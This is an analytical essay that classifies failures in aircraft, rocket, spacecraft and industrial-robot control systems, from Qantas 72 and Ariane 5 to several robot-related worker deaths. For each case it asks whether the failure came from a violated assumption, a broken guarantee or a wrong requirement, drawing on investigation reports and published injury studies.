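The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset event* (2007) traces the problem back four years. The 777's motion and air data unit contained six accelerometers so that it could keep working if some failed.

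1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed and began to give false high readings. The unit detected this and stopped using it.
2. The crew or engineers later switched the aircraft's electrical power off and on, as happens routinely, and the unit restarted.
3. In August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed during a climb out of Perth. A "latent software anomaly" then let the unit use accelerometer 5 again.

The false accelerations reached the autopilot and the flight computer. The crew saw simultaneous warnings that they were flying too fast and too slowly. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots before the pilots regained control.

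Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, explain how the anomaly survived. The software was required to check the status of critical components, but early versions did this incorrectly. Other checks hid the error until version 4 exposed it, and it remained through version 7, which was on the aircraft in 2005. After a restart, the unit no longer treated accelerometer 5 as unusable, although its memory contained a record of the failure.

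This looks like an ordinary bug. Trying to prove that the unit never used a sensor it had already rejected would have uncovered it. The unit's safety also does not seem to have depended on only one accelerometer failing. Four other units of this type had lost two accelerometers without sending out false data, and operators were allowed three days to replace a unit after a second failure triggered a warning.

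The 777 incident is therefore a broken guarantee under the wide boundary. It remains a violated assumption under the narrow boundary, which includes the autopilot and flight computer but not the unit that supplies their data. Rushby's reading gives the right code for the controller but does not explain what went wrong inside the data unit.

The aircraft's tolerance of faults also helped to cause the incident. Because the unit worked well without accelerometer 5, nobody had to replace it, and Boeing told operators that replacement was an economic decision. But a second form of fault tolerance reduced the first pitching movement, because the flight computer compared the unit's accelerations with those from a backup. According to Johnson and Holloway, engineers had considered this feature unnecessary during analysis and testing.

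### The A340 fuel emergency

In the A340 fuel emergency of February 2005, the computer in charge could not send commands to the pumps. Rushby notes that both fuel computers met the minimum standard for flight despite their known faults. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

The failed connection counts as a violated assumption under the narrow boundary and a broken guarantee under the wide one, because the computers and their connections are parts of the aircraft. The rule for activating the backup was also wrong. The designers expected the aircraft to fly with faulty computers, but the backup started only if both computers reported failure, and a computer that could calculate but not communicate did not count as failed.

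A simple runtime monitor might have caught the problem. Rushby suggests checking that the pumps run at least once an hour, which requires no knowledge of what is wrong with the computers.

### The filter on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its flight computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 seriously.

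The aircraft had three units that measured the angle of attack and other quantities. One had begun to send spikes, which were brief false values marked as valid. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) found that the unit was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another, but could not establish why.

The flight computers had a filter for bad values, which normally used the average of units 1 and 2 and compared all three for consistency. It failed as follows:

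1. Unit 1 sent a spike. The computers noticed that it differed from the other two values and ignored it. For the next 1.2 seconds they used a value stored in memory.
2. After 1.2 seconds they accepted the next values from units 1 and 2 as valid.
3. Another spike, of 50.6°, was present at that moment. Averaging it with the correct value from unit 2 gave 26°.
4. The computers concluded that the angle of attack was dangerously high and pushed the nose down.

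Airbus had chosen 1.2 seconds as the longest time the aircraft could safely rely on an old value during a manoeuvre. For most other measurements, the computers used the median of the three units' values, which a single bad unit cannot push outside the range of the two good ones. For angle of attack, the average of two values was preferable because of the sensors' positions on the aircraft.

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing a different problem. The A330 and A340 originally had the same filter as the smaller A320, but a test flight in December 1991 revealed a problem with it. Airbus added the 1.2-second rule when it redesigned the filter, and did not find the new weakness in its reviews, simulations or tests.

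This case is hard to classify. The written requirement was that the aircraft behave acceptably if one angle-of-attack value "ran away", and the filter could handle that. A strict reader could say the controller met its requirement but the requirement was incomplete. The ATSB considers that description but does not find it very useful, because nobody would have written a requirement about repeated spikes without already knowing about the problem.

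Airbus told the investigators it had assumed that the filter could cope with any problem in a single unit, though the ATSB found no formal statement of this. That belief concerns what the controller does rather than the world outside it, and a safety argument is supposed to prove such beliefs. Anyone trying to prove that one faulty unit could not cause a dive would have had to examine what happens when the 1.2 seconds run out. Only one unit was faulty, so the assumption that the other two worked was true. "Broken guarantee" is therefore the best code under both boundaries, though it depends on accepting a requirement that Airbus held but apparently did not write down.

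The ATSB also compared the event with the certification limits. It was the only such event in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 in 100 million hours. The regulator's limit for a hazardous failure was one in 10 million hours, so the aircraft appears to have met it. But a single event leaves the true rate very uncertain, and even a rate of twice the limit would be just about compatible with the record. Airbus's target was stricter, at one in a billion hours. If the aircraft had met that target, the chance of at least one such event in 28 million hours would have been about 3 per cent.

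Airbus had considered two units failing at once and calculated that its target was met. The calculation may have been correct for that scenario, but it could not include one that nobody had thought of.

### The A320 updates of November 2025

A more recent dive is still hard to classify. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to a copy of the official record in NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database. The crew diverted to Tampa.

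Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix. According to *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the alert that Airbus sent to airlines, the vulnerability affected one type of elevator and aileron computer, which moves control surfaces on the tail and wings, and only when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the computer could move the elevators so far that the aircraft's structure might fail.

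European and US regulators ordered airlines to remove the affected version from vulnerable aircraft before their next flight. Airlines usually went back to the previous version, L103+. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US aircraft covered by the order might need the change, at three hours of work each. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the European emergency order in July 2026 and also allows other approved versions.

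High-energy particles can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. A software update could make a computer more vulnerable to this because software provides some of the protection. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes working on landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of all critical data so that it could detect and restore a corrupted copy. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind and without a cross-check by another channel. Daniels presents this explicitly as a guess, and the NTSB was still investigating when the paper was written in May 2026.

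The official descriptions suggest different codes. Solar radiation sounds like a violated assumption about the environment. The FAA and EASA refer to a computer malfunction, which sounds like a broken guarantee. The NTSB mentions a concern about the software's design, which could mean a wrong requirement.

The radiation explanation is weaker than it first appears. Newser's *Cosmic Ray From Distant Star Suspected in Jet Emergency* reports that Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, found that solar activity had been normal that day and suspected a cosmic ray instead. Cosmic rays reach cruising aircraft all the time, so a safety argument cannot reasonably assume there will be none. Airbus also said that earlier software versions for the same type of computer were not affected, so the aircraft could have been protected. The event is probably a broken guarantee under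 the wide boundary but undetermined under the narrow one, where the classification depends on whether the software's requirements included tolerating corrupted data.

### The cases on both boundaries

| Case | Contributing cause | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Pilots did not respond to MCAS as assumed | Violated assumption (contested) | Violated assumption (contested) |
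| Air France 447 | Pilots could not fly safely without airspeed data | Violated assumption | Violated assumption |
| Überlingen | One crew did the opposite of what TCAS advised | Violated assumption | Violated assumption |
| Boeing 777 | Data unit reused a failed accelerometer | Violated assumption | Broken guarantee |
| Airbus A340 | Computer in charge could not reach the pumps | Violated assumption | Broken guarantee |
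| Airbus A340 | Backup started only if both computers reported failure | Wrong requirement | Wrong requirement |
| Qantas 72 | Filter accepted a second spike | Broken guarantee (contested) | Broken guarantee (contested) |
| Airbus A320 | Particle probably corrupted flight-control data | Undetermined | Broken guarantee (probable) |

Violated assumptions account for five of the eight causes under the narrow boundary and three under the wide one. These are well-known cases that differ in kind, so the proportions do not estimate how common each type of failure is. But the three under the wide boundary are all assumptions about pilots. When an aircraft has several sensors for each quantity, its safety may depend more on the crew than on anything else outside the machine.

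### Why certified software usually meets its requirements

Only the Qantas filter counts as a broken guarantee under the narrow boundary, and even that is debatable. Rushby attributes this to certification, which he says is very effective at making software match its written requirements. DO-178B, the main guideline for aircraft software when Rushby wrote, divides software into levels by how much harm a failure could do. At the highest level, developers must write detailed requirements and test the code rigorously against them.

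The tests must also meet a standard called modified condition/decision coverage. If the software takes an action only when conditions A and B are both true, the tests must show that changing either one alone can change the decision. Three tests are enough: both true, only A false, and only B false. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination, so thorough testing is practical.

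On the A330 and A340, Airbus also reduced the chance that a programmer would misunderstand a requirement. Its engineers wrote the functional requirements in a graphical language with strict rules, and a program turned much of this specification directly into code.

Neither method can show that the requirements are right. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the product meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements are correct and complete. Rushby cites critics who argue that DO-178B is about correct software, not safe aircraft. The ATSB reports wide agreement that when software contributes to an accident, the requirements are usually at fault. It also notes that nobody had systematically studied this for flight-control systems, so the agreement rests partly on experience and on surveys of other aerospace software.

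Compliance with DO-178B did not keep a bug out of the software in the 777's data unit, and the bug lasted through several versions. The developers had tested the software against its requirements, but not with an accelerometer failure followed by a restart and a second failure. The Qantas filter also failed only when two events occurred in a particular order, exactly 1.2 seconds apart. Tests can cover each individual decision in the software without trying such a sequence, whereas a proof about the software has to hold for every sequence that its assumptions allow.

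## Surveys of control software failures in aerospace and industry

The ATSB had no systematic study to draw on in 2011, but NASA has since surveyed software failures across aerospace. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. Of these, 31 involved spacecraft, 8 launch vehicles, 8 aircraft and 2 missiles. The other 6 came from medicine and business.

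Two NASA teams spent two years collecting and classifying the incidents. They included every well-documented case they could find in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused a loss or a close call that a change to the software might have prevented. Many of the events this last condition excludes would be violated assumptions, so the sample probably contains too few of them.

| Question | Answer | Share of incidents |
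|---|---|---|
| How did the software fail? | Wrong output | 85% |
| | No output | 15% |
| Where did the error originate? | Code or logic | 58% |
| | Configurable data | 16% |
| | Sensor input | 15% |
| | Commands from operators | 11% |
| Could extra code have prevented it? | Yes | 40% |
| Was it an ordinary programming error? | Yes | 18% |
| Could the project reasonably have foreseen it? | No | 16% |

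The study's abstract gives the share of programming errors as 16 per cent, but the teams marked 10 of the 55 incidents as programming errors, which is 18 per cent. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) also gives 18 per cent.

The 85 per cent figure matters mainly for monitoring. A simple timer can detect that a computer has stopped producing output, but detecting wrong output requires independent information about what the output should be. The figure does not help to distinguish false assumptions from arithmetic bugs, because software with either problem usually keeps producing output, as MCAS did when it acted on a false assumption.

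The teams traced none of the incidents to a compiler, operating system or development tool. Researchers who search for bugs in such tools have found many, so either these bugs rarely cause accidents or investigators rarely recognise them when they do.

### Why 58 per cent and 18 per cent are both right

The 58 per cent figure describes where the error was and the 18 per cent figure describes what kind of error it was, so they are not competing estimates of how many failures programmers caused. The "code or logic" category includes missing code and code that correctly implements an incomplete requirement. Of the 32 incidents in this category, the teams marked 14 as missing code and 8 as programming errors, counting one incident as both, and the other 11 were neither.

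A Delta III rocket was lost in 1998 because of an oscillation in its control system that its engineers had not anticipated. The teams attributed the loss to the code because different control software could have coped. But proving that the software met its requirements would not have saved the rocket if those requirements were based on wrong assumptions about how it would move.

The 18 per cent figure is therefore closer to the share of failures that such a proof would have prevented. It is still a rough guide, because some of the 11 unexplained code errors may also be broken guarantees, and some of the programming errors may involve hidden assumptions. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers. A rounding error in the Patriot's timekeeping grew the longer the system ran. Restarting it would have cleared the error, so the software may have been adequate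 for shorter periods of use.

The 40 per cent for missing code can include causes other than false assumptions, because the teams asked only whether, in hindsight, adding code could have averted the incident. The programmers may have believed something false about the world, or they may simply have left out a step. For example, the teams gave Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX the same codes (sensor input, missing code, and not reasonably foreseeable), although the Qantas filter probably failed to meet its guarantee and the MAX crashes came from a false assumption about pilots.

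Prokop leaves root causes to later work and notes that the software in all 55 cases arguably did exactly what it was programmed to do.

### Ariane 5

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, was one of the ten incidents that NASA coded as programming errors. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Much of that system's software came from Ariane 4.

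1. The unit ran an alignment function that was useful only before lift-off. It continued for about 40 seconds into the flight because Ariane 4 had needed it in case of a late hold in the countdown.
2. The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity. About 30 seconds after lift-off, this value became too large to convert into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.
3. The code had no protection against this error, so the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier.
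4. The failed unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

The engineers left the conversion unprotected deliberately. They had identified seven variables that could cause such an error, but their target of 80 per cent for the computer's maximum workload limited how much protection they could add. They protected four of the variables and left the other three unprotected because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

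The assumption that horizontal velocity would stay within the range the software could handle was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built it up five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the inertial reference unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

Experts have classified the Ariane 5 failure in very different ways. The Inquiry Board blamed specification and design errors. Ladkin (1998) prefers to call it a requirements error, though he also partly blames the programming language for not forcing programmers to state that they had left an error unhandled. RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure* cites Gérard Le Lann's argument that it was a systems engineering failure with little connection to software.

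*Ariane 5* (Nuseibeh, 1997) collects different specialists' explanations of the rocket's failure. Programmers saw a programming error, designers a design error, requirements engineers a failure to analyse changed requirements, and test engineers a lack of testing. Nuseibeh considers all of these valid but prefers to call it a failure of risk management. Leaving a variable unprotected was the right decision for Ariane 4, and nobody reviewed that decision for Ariane 5.

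The proof test gives a more definite answer, although it depends on the boundary. A proof that the inertial unit would not shut down needs an upper limit on horizontal velocity. If the proof assumed Ariane 4's limit, it could succeed and the rocket would still break up. If Ariane 5 had stayed within that limit, the software would have worked. The failure therefore counts as a violated assumption for the unit's software. It also counts as one under the narrow boundary, which includes only the main computer and takes the unit's data as given.

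If the system is defined as the whole rocket, the Ariane 5 loss counts as a broken guarantee. The planned trajectory was a property of the rocket, so a proof about the whole rocket would have had to use Ariane 5's real velocity, which would have exposed the overflow.

The rule that shut down the unit looks like a wrong requirement, but it also depended on the designers' assumption that errors would come from random hardware faults, which would leave the backup working. If both units run the same faulty software, the same error can disable the backup too.

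Even attempting a proof might have helped, because someone would have had to write down the velocity limit. The partners had agreed on the assumption, but the Inquiry Board found it "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption the flight software makes about the values that equipment supplies. A ground test with a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory would also have exposed the problem.

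### Spacecraft software that did what its designers intended

The engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that software in accidents usually works as designed. Her paper *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five losses from 1996 to 1999, including Ariane 5. The cases came from a wider study of aerospace accidents that involved software, and Leveson analyzed them alone, mainly from official reports. All five are also among NASA's 55 incidents, so her paper and the NASA study are not independent evidence.

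The clearest example is probably Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its landing legs were supposed to signal contact with the ground, but they also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software probably mistook the false signal for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, though nobody can be certain because the lander was lost.

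This failure is a violated assumption under the narrow boundary if the software requirements are the standard, because the program relied on a touchdown signal meaning touchdown. But the project had also required the flight software to protect against premature touchdown signals, and the software broke that guarantee. An analyst therefore has to specify which document contains the requirement, as well as where the system ends.

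On the Mars Climate Orbiter mission, a ground program supplied thruster data in English units when the navigation software needed metric ones. The program's developers said that their interface specification required metric units. They had adapted software from an earlier mission and overlooked a conversion factor of 4.45 buried in an equation. On that account, the ground program failed to meet its specification. But Leveson also cites a claim that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had never specified the units, in which case the navigators were relying on an unstated assumption. On either account, the data violated the navigation software's assumption that it would receive metric units.

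The loss of a Milstar satellite in 1999 fits Leveson's argument less well. An engineer entered a wrong constant into the software of the Centaur upper stage, and the software then treated the measured roll rate as zero. The stage lost control and left the satellite in a useless orbit. This was an ordinary mistake in the flight software's data, and a proof that covered the actual constants would have caught it. The independent checkers had checked the software with default values rather than the constants that flew.

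### Errors found before launch

As firmer evidence, Leveson cites *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993), which classified 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo space probes. Lutz counted 87 errors in Voyager and 122 in Galileo as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Like the bugs in open-source driving software, these were potential failures that engineers caught in time.

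Lutz asked three questions in turn about each error: what was wrong in the program, what human mistake caused it, and what weakness in the development process led to that mistake. On the first question, about half of the safety-related errors (52 per cent for Voyager and 47 per cent for Galileo) were cases in which the software did not follow its functional requirements, so they look like faults in the controller.

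At the second step, the main cause was that developers had not recognised or understood the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind involved missing requirements. An error can therefore look like faulty code or a faulty requirement, depending on how far back the analyst traces it. A proof against the written requirements would show that developers had misunderstood one of them, but not that one was missing.

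Errors at the interfaces between software and other components are the most likely to involve violated assumptions. Lutz linked them to undocumented hardware behaviour and poor communication between teams, which left programmers with false beliefs about the equipment. The false signals on Mars Polar Lander were a later example.

Lutz and Mikulski (2004) report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers continue to discover requirements for complex systems such as spacecraft after deployment.

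Ladkin repeats the claim that requirements errors cause over 90 per cent of failures in safety-critical systems, and attributes it to a JPL study that "has become folklore". Johnson and Holloway object to such generalisations in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software*. After an accident, it is easy to think of a requirement that would have prevented it, but this does not show that engineers could have identified the requirement beforehand or that its absence was the main cause.

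### Control systems in industry

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), studied incidents involving industrial control systems. *Out of control* (2003) uses the same incident analysis as its first edition in 1995. HSE wanted to raise awareness of preventable defects and presented incidents that straightforward precautions could have avoided, so the proportions of causes among them may not be typical of industry.

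HSE itself analysed 34 incidents, describing 12 in detail and summarising the other 22. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the primary causes as percentages, and the approximate numbers below are calculated from them.

| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents | Likely code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 | Violated assumption or wrong requirement |
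| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 | Often violated assumption |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 | Mostly broken guarantee |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 | Often violated assumption |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 | Depends on the boundary |

A specification fault may or may not involve a violated assumption. Suppose a specification requires a controller to close a tank's inlet valve when the tank is 90 per cent full, because its author believes the tank fills slowly. If the pump is faster than the author thought and the tank overflows, the failure comes from a violated assumption. But if a specification requires a machine to restart automatically after a power cut, and the machine injures a worker who is clearing a jam, the requirement itself was wrong.

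Changes after commissioning are more likely to violate assumptions, because they can make a true assumption false. If the factory replaces the tank's pump with a faster one, the tank may overflow even though the controller and its specification have not changed. Reusing Ariane 4's software on the faster Ariane 5 had a similar effect.

The SOHO solar observatory, another of Leveson's five cases, also failed after a change. In 1998 its operators modified their ground procedures, partly to reduce wear on the gyroscopes. The control software then used data from a gyroscope that had no power, and the operators lost contact with the spacecraft for four months. Other changes can cause failures by putting a new bug into the program.

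HSE's categories leave a wide range for the share of incidents caused by false assumptions. If every change after commissioning violated an assumption but no other incident did, the share would be 7 of 34, or 21 per cent. Adding all the faults in specification, operation and maintenance would raise it to 27 of 34, or 79 per cent. Even the lower figure is too high if some of the changes introduced ordinary bugs.

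Johnson and Holloway give different figures for the same HSE study: 40 per cent for requirements, 26 per cent for hardware failures, 17 per cent for system use, 11 per cent for software bugs and 6 per cent for maintenance. It is unclear where these figures come from, but they include hardware failures, which the breakdown by stage does not show separately. Under the narrow boundary, many hardware failures would count as violated assumptions. Both breakdowns give similarly low figures for the stage where programmers do most of their work, with 11 per cent for software bugs in this one and 15 per cent for design and implementation in the breakdown by stage.

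## Injury and death records of industrial robots

The controller of a conventional industrial robot usually has no information about people. It moves an arm through a programmed sequence, often fast enough to kill, on the assumption that nobody is within reach. Nearly all the safeguards that designers build into the installation are meant to keep that assumption true.

### The empty-cell assumption

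A conventional robot works in an enclosure called a cell. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator, describes the usual protections:

- A fence keeps workers away from the robot while it runs automatically.
- An interlock on the gate stops the robot when someone opens it. Light curtains, which detect a person crossing a set of beams, can do the same.
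- Before maintenance, workers follow a lockout procedure. They cut the power and secure the switch or gate with their own lock, so that nobody can restart the robot while they are inside.
- A worker who needs the robot powered, for instance to program it, switches it to manual mode. The arm then moves at no more than 250 mm per second, and only while the worker holds a switch in its middle position.

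The fence, interlock and lockout together support the assumption that nobody is within reach while the robot can move. The exception is manual mode, where the low speed and the hand-held switch protect the worker instead.

Safety depends unusually heavily on the assumption that the cell is empty. When no one is inside, even a badly programmed robot cannot strike anyone unless it throws something over the fence, but a robot that follows its program perfectly can kill a person who has entered the cell.

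Injury counts are hard to interpret. Whenever a robot strikes a worker inside its cell, the assumption that the cell was empty was false. To find out whether the controller also failed, an analyst has to know whether the robot departed from its program.

### What the injury studies counted

For *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", checked each match by hand, and found 41 deaths. Of these, 34 (83 per cent) involved stationary robots, and in 32 (78 per cent) a robot moving under its own power struck the worker.

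At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. The records describe the task in 17 of those cases, and 12 of those 17 people were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These jobs bring a person into a space the designers assumed would be empty, so the person's safety depends mainly on the lockout.

Layne treats the figures from the narratives as minimums. Only about a quarter of the narratives mention a cell, cage or curtain. The share that mention maintenance rose from 42 per cent in the first half of the period to 73 per cent in the second, perhaps only because the later narratives were more detailed. The study does not report how many robots were following their programs or how many interlocks worked, so the 32 deaths cannot be divided between violated assumptions and broken guarantees.

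Non-fatal injuries show a similar pattern. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) analysed severe injury reports collected by OSHA and found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, mainly amputating fingers and breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mainly breaking bones in the legs and feet. The researchers recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. A hand can be within a robot's reach while the rest of the body is outside it, so the empty-cell assumption must be that no part of anyone's body is within reach. They also ask for more detailed and structured reports.

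The largest study appears to contradict the idea that industrial robots are fenced off from people. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched insurance claims for robot-related words, had three reviewers read each of the 2,399 matches, and kept 1,076. They classified 76 per cent of these as involving robot arms in collaborative applications, where people and robots share a workspace.

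The "collaborative" label on three-quarters of the injuries may often mean only that someone was working with the robot when the injury happened, not that the robot was designed to work safely beside people. The claims go back to 2001 and were more numerous in the early years, before the safety standards covered robots designed for such work in any detail. The reviewers also worked from narratives of one to three sentences. In 55 per cent of the claims they could not tell whether the robot was caged, and in 33 per cent they could not tell whether it had power.

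Many of the 1,076 Ohio claims were not robot failures in any useful sense. The robot had no power in at least 19 per cent of them, and about a fifth of the injuries came from overexertion, which includes straining one's back while lifting robot parts. Using all the claims as the denominator would therefore understate the share of failures that came from false assumptions.

### Two operators and the gaps in the fence

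Investigations of individual deaths contain more of the necessary detail. In *Working with robots*, Etherton and Collins (1990) described two deaths that they and colleagues at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had investigated.

The first man operated a robot that removed parts from a die-casting machine. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks before the accident. He went into the cell while the robot was running, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. His employer had installed the pole to stop the arm from swinging into the aisle if its controls failed. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, and his colleagues needed about half an hour to free him.

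The second man had worked with his robot for nine years. On 11 October 1986 it hit him in the chest and held him down on a conveyor. Etherton and Collins write that the arm was making "a normal programmed move". The same robot had hit him on the head ten months earlier, also while he was in its work area during automatic operation. After that, his employer added a gate with an interlock and told him again to stop the robot before going in.

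Both cells had interlocked gates, but both had openings that let a person enter without stopping the robot. In the second cell, only half of the folding gate had an interlock.

These deaths count as violated assumptions under the narrow boundary, which includes only the robot and the program that moves it. The wide boundary adds the fence, the gate switches and the sensors, and under it the deaths are broken guarantees. The designers intended each cell to admit people only through a gate that stopped the robot, but both cells had other openings, which anyone trying to prove the guarantee would have found. The interlocked gate was in effect the cell's only sensor for people, so the cell could not detect anyone who entered through a gap in the fence.

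After the deaths, both employers put up six-foot fences without gaps. The second also added a time limit to the robot's program, which would cut the robot's power if a movement took too long. This simple runtime monitor could release someone the robot had pinned, but it does not keep people out.

### Wanda Holbrook

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at a factory in Ionia, Michigan, that made trailer hitches. She died on 7 July 2015 on a line divided into zones, each with its own robots and door. Walls between the zones dropped partway so that robots could pass parts across. US District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021) sets out the likely sequence:

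1. A robot reached over a lowered wall to take a hitch out of the welding zone. The hitch was misaligned, and the robot stopped with its arm across the wall.
2. Holbrook entered that robot's own zone through the door, which shut the zone down.
3. She needed to get into the welding zone to free the arm. The procedure was to leave, press a button at the welding zone's door and wait for a green light. This would have stopped the welding robots and closed the zone off from its neighbours. Instead, she climbed over the lowered wall.
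4. She moved the arm out of the way. Sensors in the welding zone then apparently registered an empty fixture, although a hitch was still in it. A shift of four millimetres was enough to cause such an error.
5. A robot from the zone on the other side brought in the next hitch and crushed her head.

Her husband's lawsuit at first blamed a malfunctioning robot, according to Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death*. The later account suggests that the robot followed its program for an empty fixture. The false sensor reading contributed to her death, but it is not coded separately because the safety argument relied on no one being in the zone, not on the sensors that detected hitches.

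One official document, Michigan State University's *Case 404*, points to a possible controller failure. It does not name Holbrook, but its details match. It says the program for the doors between zones was supposed to keep the two neighbouring robots from being in the welding zone at the same time, yet both were there when she died. If so, the program may have broken a guarantee. In the court's account, however, she had already moved the first arm out of the way, so another explanation is possible. The probable code under the narrow boundary is violated assumption.

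Under the wide boundary, the code depends on what the walls were for. An engineering manager at Prodomax, which built the line, testified that even a lowered wall was meant to stop people from crossing as Holbrook did. By that standard, the line failed to meet its guarantee. Prodomax replied that no designer can stop a user determined to evade the safety devices, which would attribute her death to a violated assumption about how workers behave. The wall rose only 37 inches (94 cm) above a platform in front of it, so the manager's description seems the better basis for the code.

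Within hours, the line was running a new program that shut down all the zones involved when anyone opened a single door. The old program was safe only if everyone in a zone had come in through that zone's door. The new one also protected people who had come in through another door, as Holbrook had, so it would presumably have saved her, but it stopped more of the line for every small fault.

### The man with the box

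In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, grabbed a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt, killing him. He worked for a company that installs such robots and was there to check whether this one was working properly. A police investigator said the robot was a machine that puts boxes on pallets, not an advanced AI system (CBS News, *Industrial robot crushes worker to death*, 2023).

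Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reports that the robot misidentified the man. But SunStar's *Robot crushes worker to death* quotes another police official as saying that the man had approached holding a box, which probably triggered the robot. In that case, the sensor may have correctly detected a box.

The assumption that the cell was empty was false on either account, so the death probably counts as a violated assumption under the narrow boundary. Its classification under the wide boundary is undetermined. The machine would have broken a guarantee if it misidentified the man as a box, but not if it detected the box he was carrying and its designers never required it to detect people. Police were also still investigating whether the machine was defective.

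### Robots that were only waiting

Holbrook's death resembles several others. The robot that killed her was idle because it had no empty fixture to fill, and after she cleared the fault, it apparently received a signal that one was available.

In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe a similar death at a water-bottling company in 2015. A driverless forklift had stopped because its sensors detected an obstruction, probably a piece of plastic on its forks. A worker apparently crouched under the raised forks, outside the sensors' view, and pulled the plastic away. The forklift then resumed work and lowered its forks onto him. The manufacturer had specified that workers should press the emergency stop before clearing an obstruction. The forklift's safety depended on workers doing this, so the death counts as a violated assumption under both boundaries.

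OSHA gives the example of a technician who cleaned a light sensor's reflector while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean reflector restored the signal the robot was waiting for, and the robot struck the technician.

A robot waiting for a signal looks much like one without power. Clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor can supply that signal while the worker is still within the robot's reach, which may be one reason these tasks are so prominent among the deaths Layne counted.

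### The search for faulty robots

OSHA lists software errors, electrical interference and faults in hydraulic controls among the sources of danger from robots, but it names workers' overfamiliarity with the robot as the most common problem in programming and maintenance. In one of its examples, someone accidentally switched on the power and a robot struck a maintenance worker's hand. Switching on the power should not make a robot move, so the accident may have involved a faulty installation as well as a missing lockout.

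A death on a car-parts line is the most plausible case of a failed safety circuit. In Michigan State University's *Case 318*, a robot's clamp pinned a technician who was kneeling in front of a parts rack. He seemed to have entered through a gate that should have tripped two light curtains and shut down the cells. Colleagues found the gate closed, its key inserted and the robot in automatic mode. The summary does not establish whether the circuit failed, someone closed the gate and restarted the robot, or he got in some other way.

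A clearer failure involved a machine that may not have been a robot. OSHA (2014) found that an employer in Belvidere, Illinois, had improperly set a device for detecting people, so the machine ran while an employee was reaching into it. The improper setting would be a broken guarantee under the wide boundary but a violated assumption under the narrow one.

| Case | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary |
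|---|---|---|
| Die-casting operator | Violated assumption | Broken guarantee |
| Machining operator, 1986 | Violated assumption | Broken guarantee |
| Holbrook, 2015 | Violated assumption (probable) | Broken guarantee (contested) |
| Driverless forklift, 2015 | Violated assumption | Violated assumption |
| Goseong, 2023 | Violated assumption (probable) | Undetermined |
| Car-parts technician | Undetermined | Undetermined |

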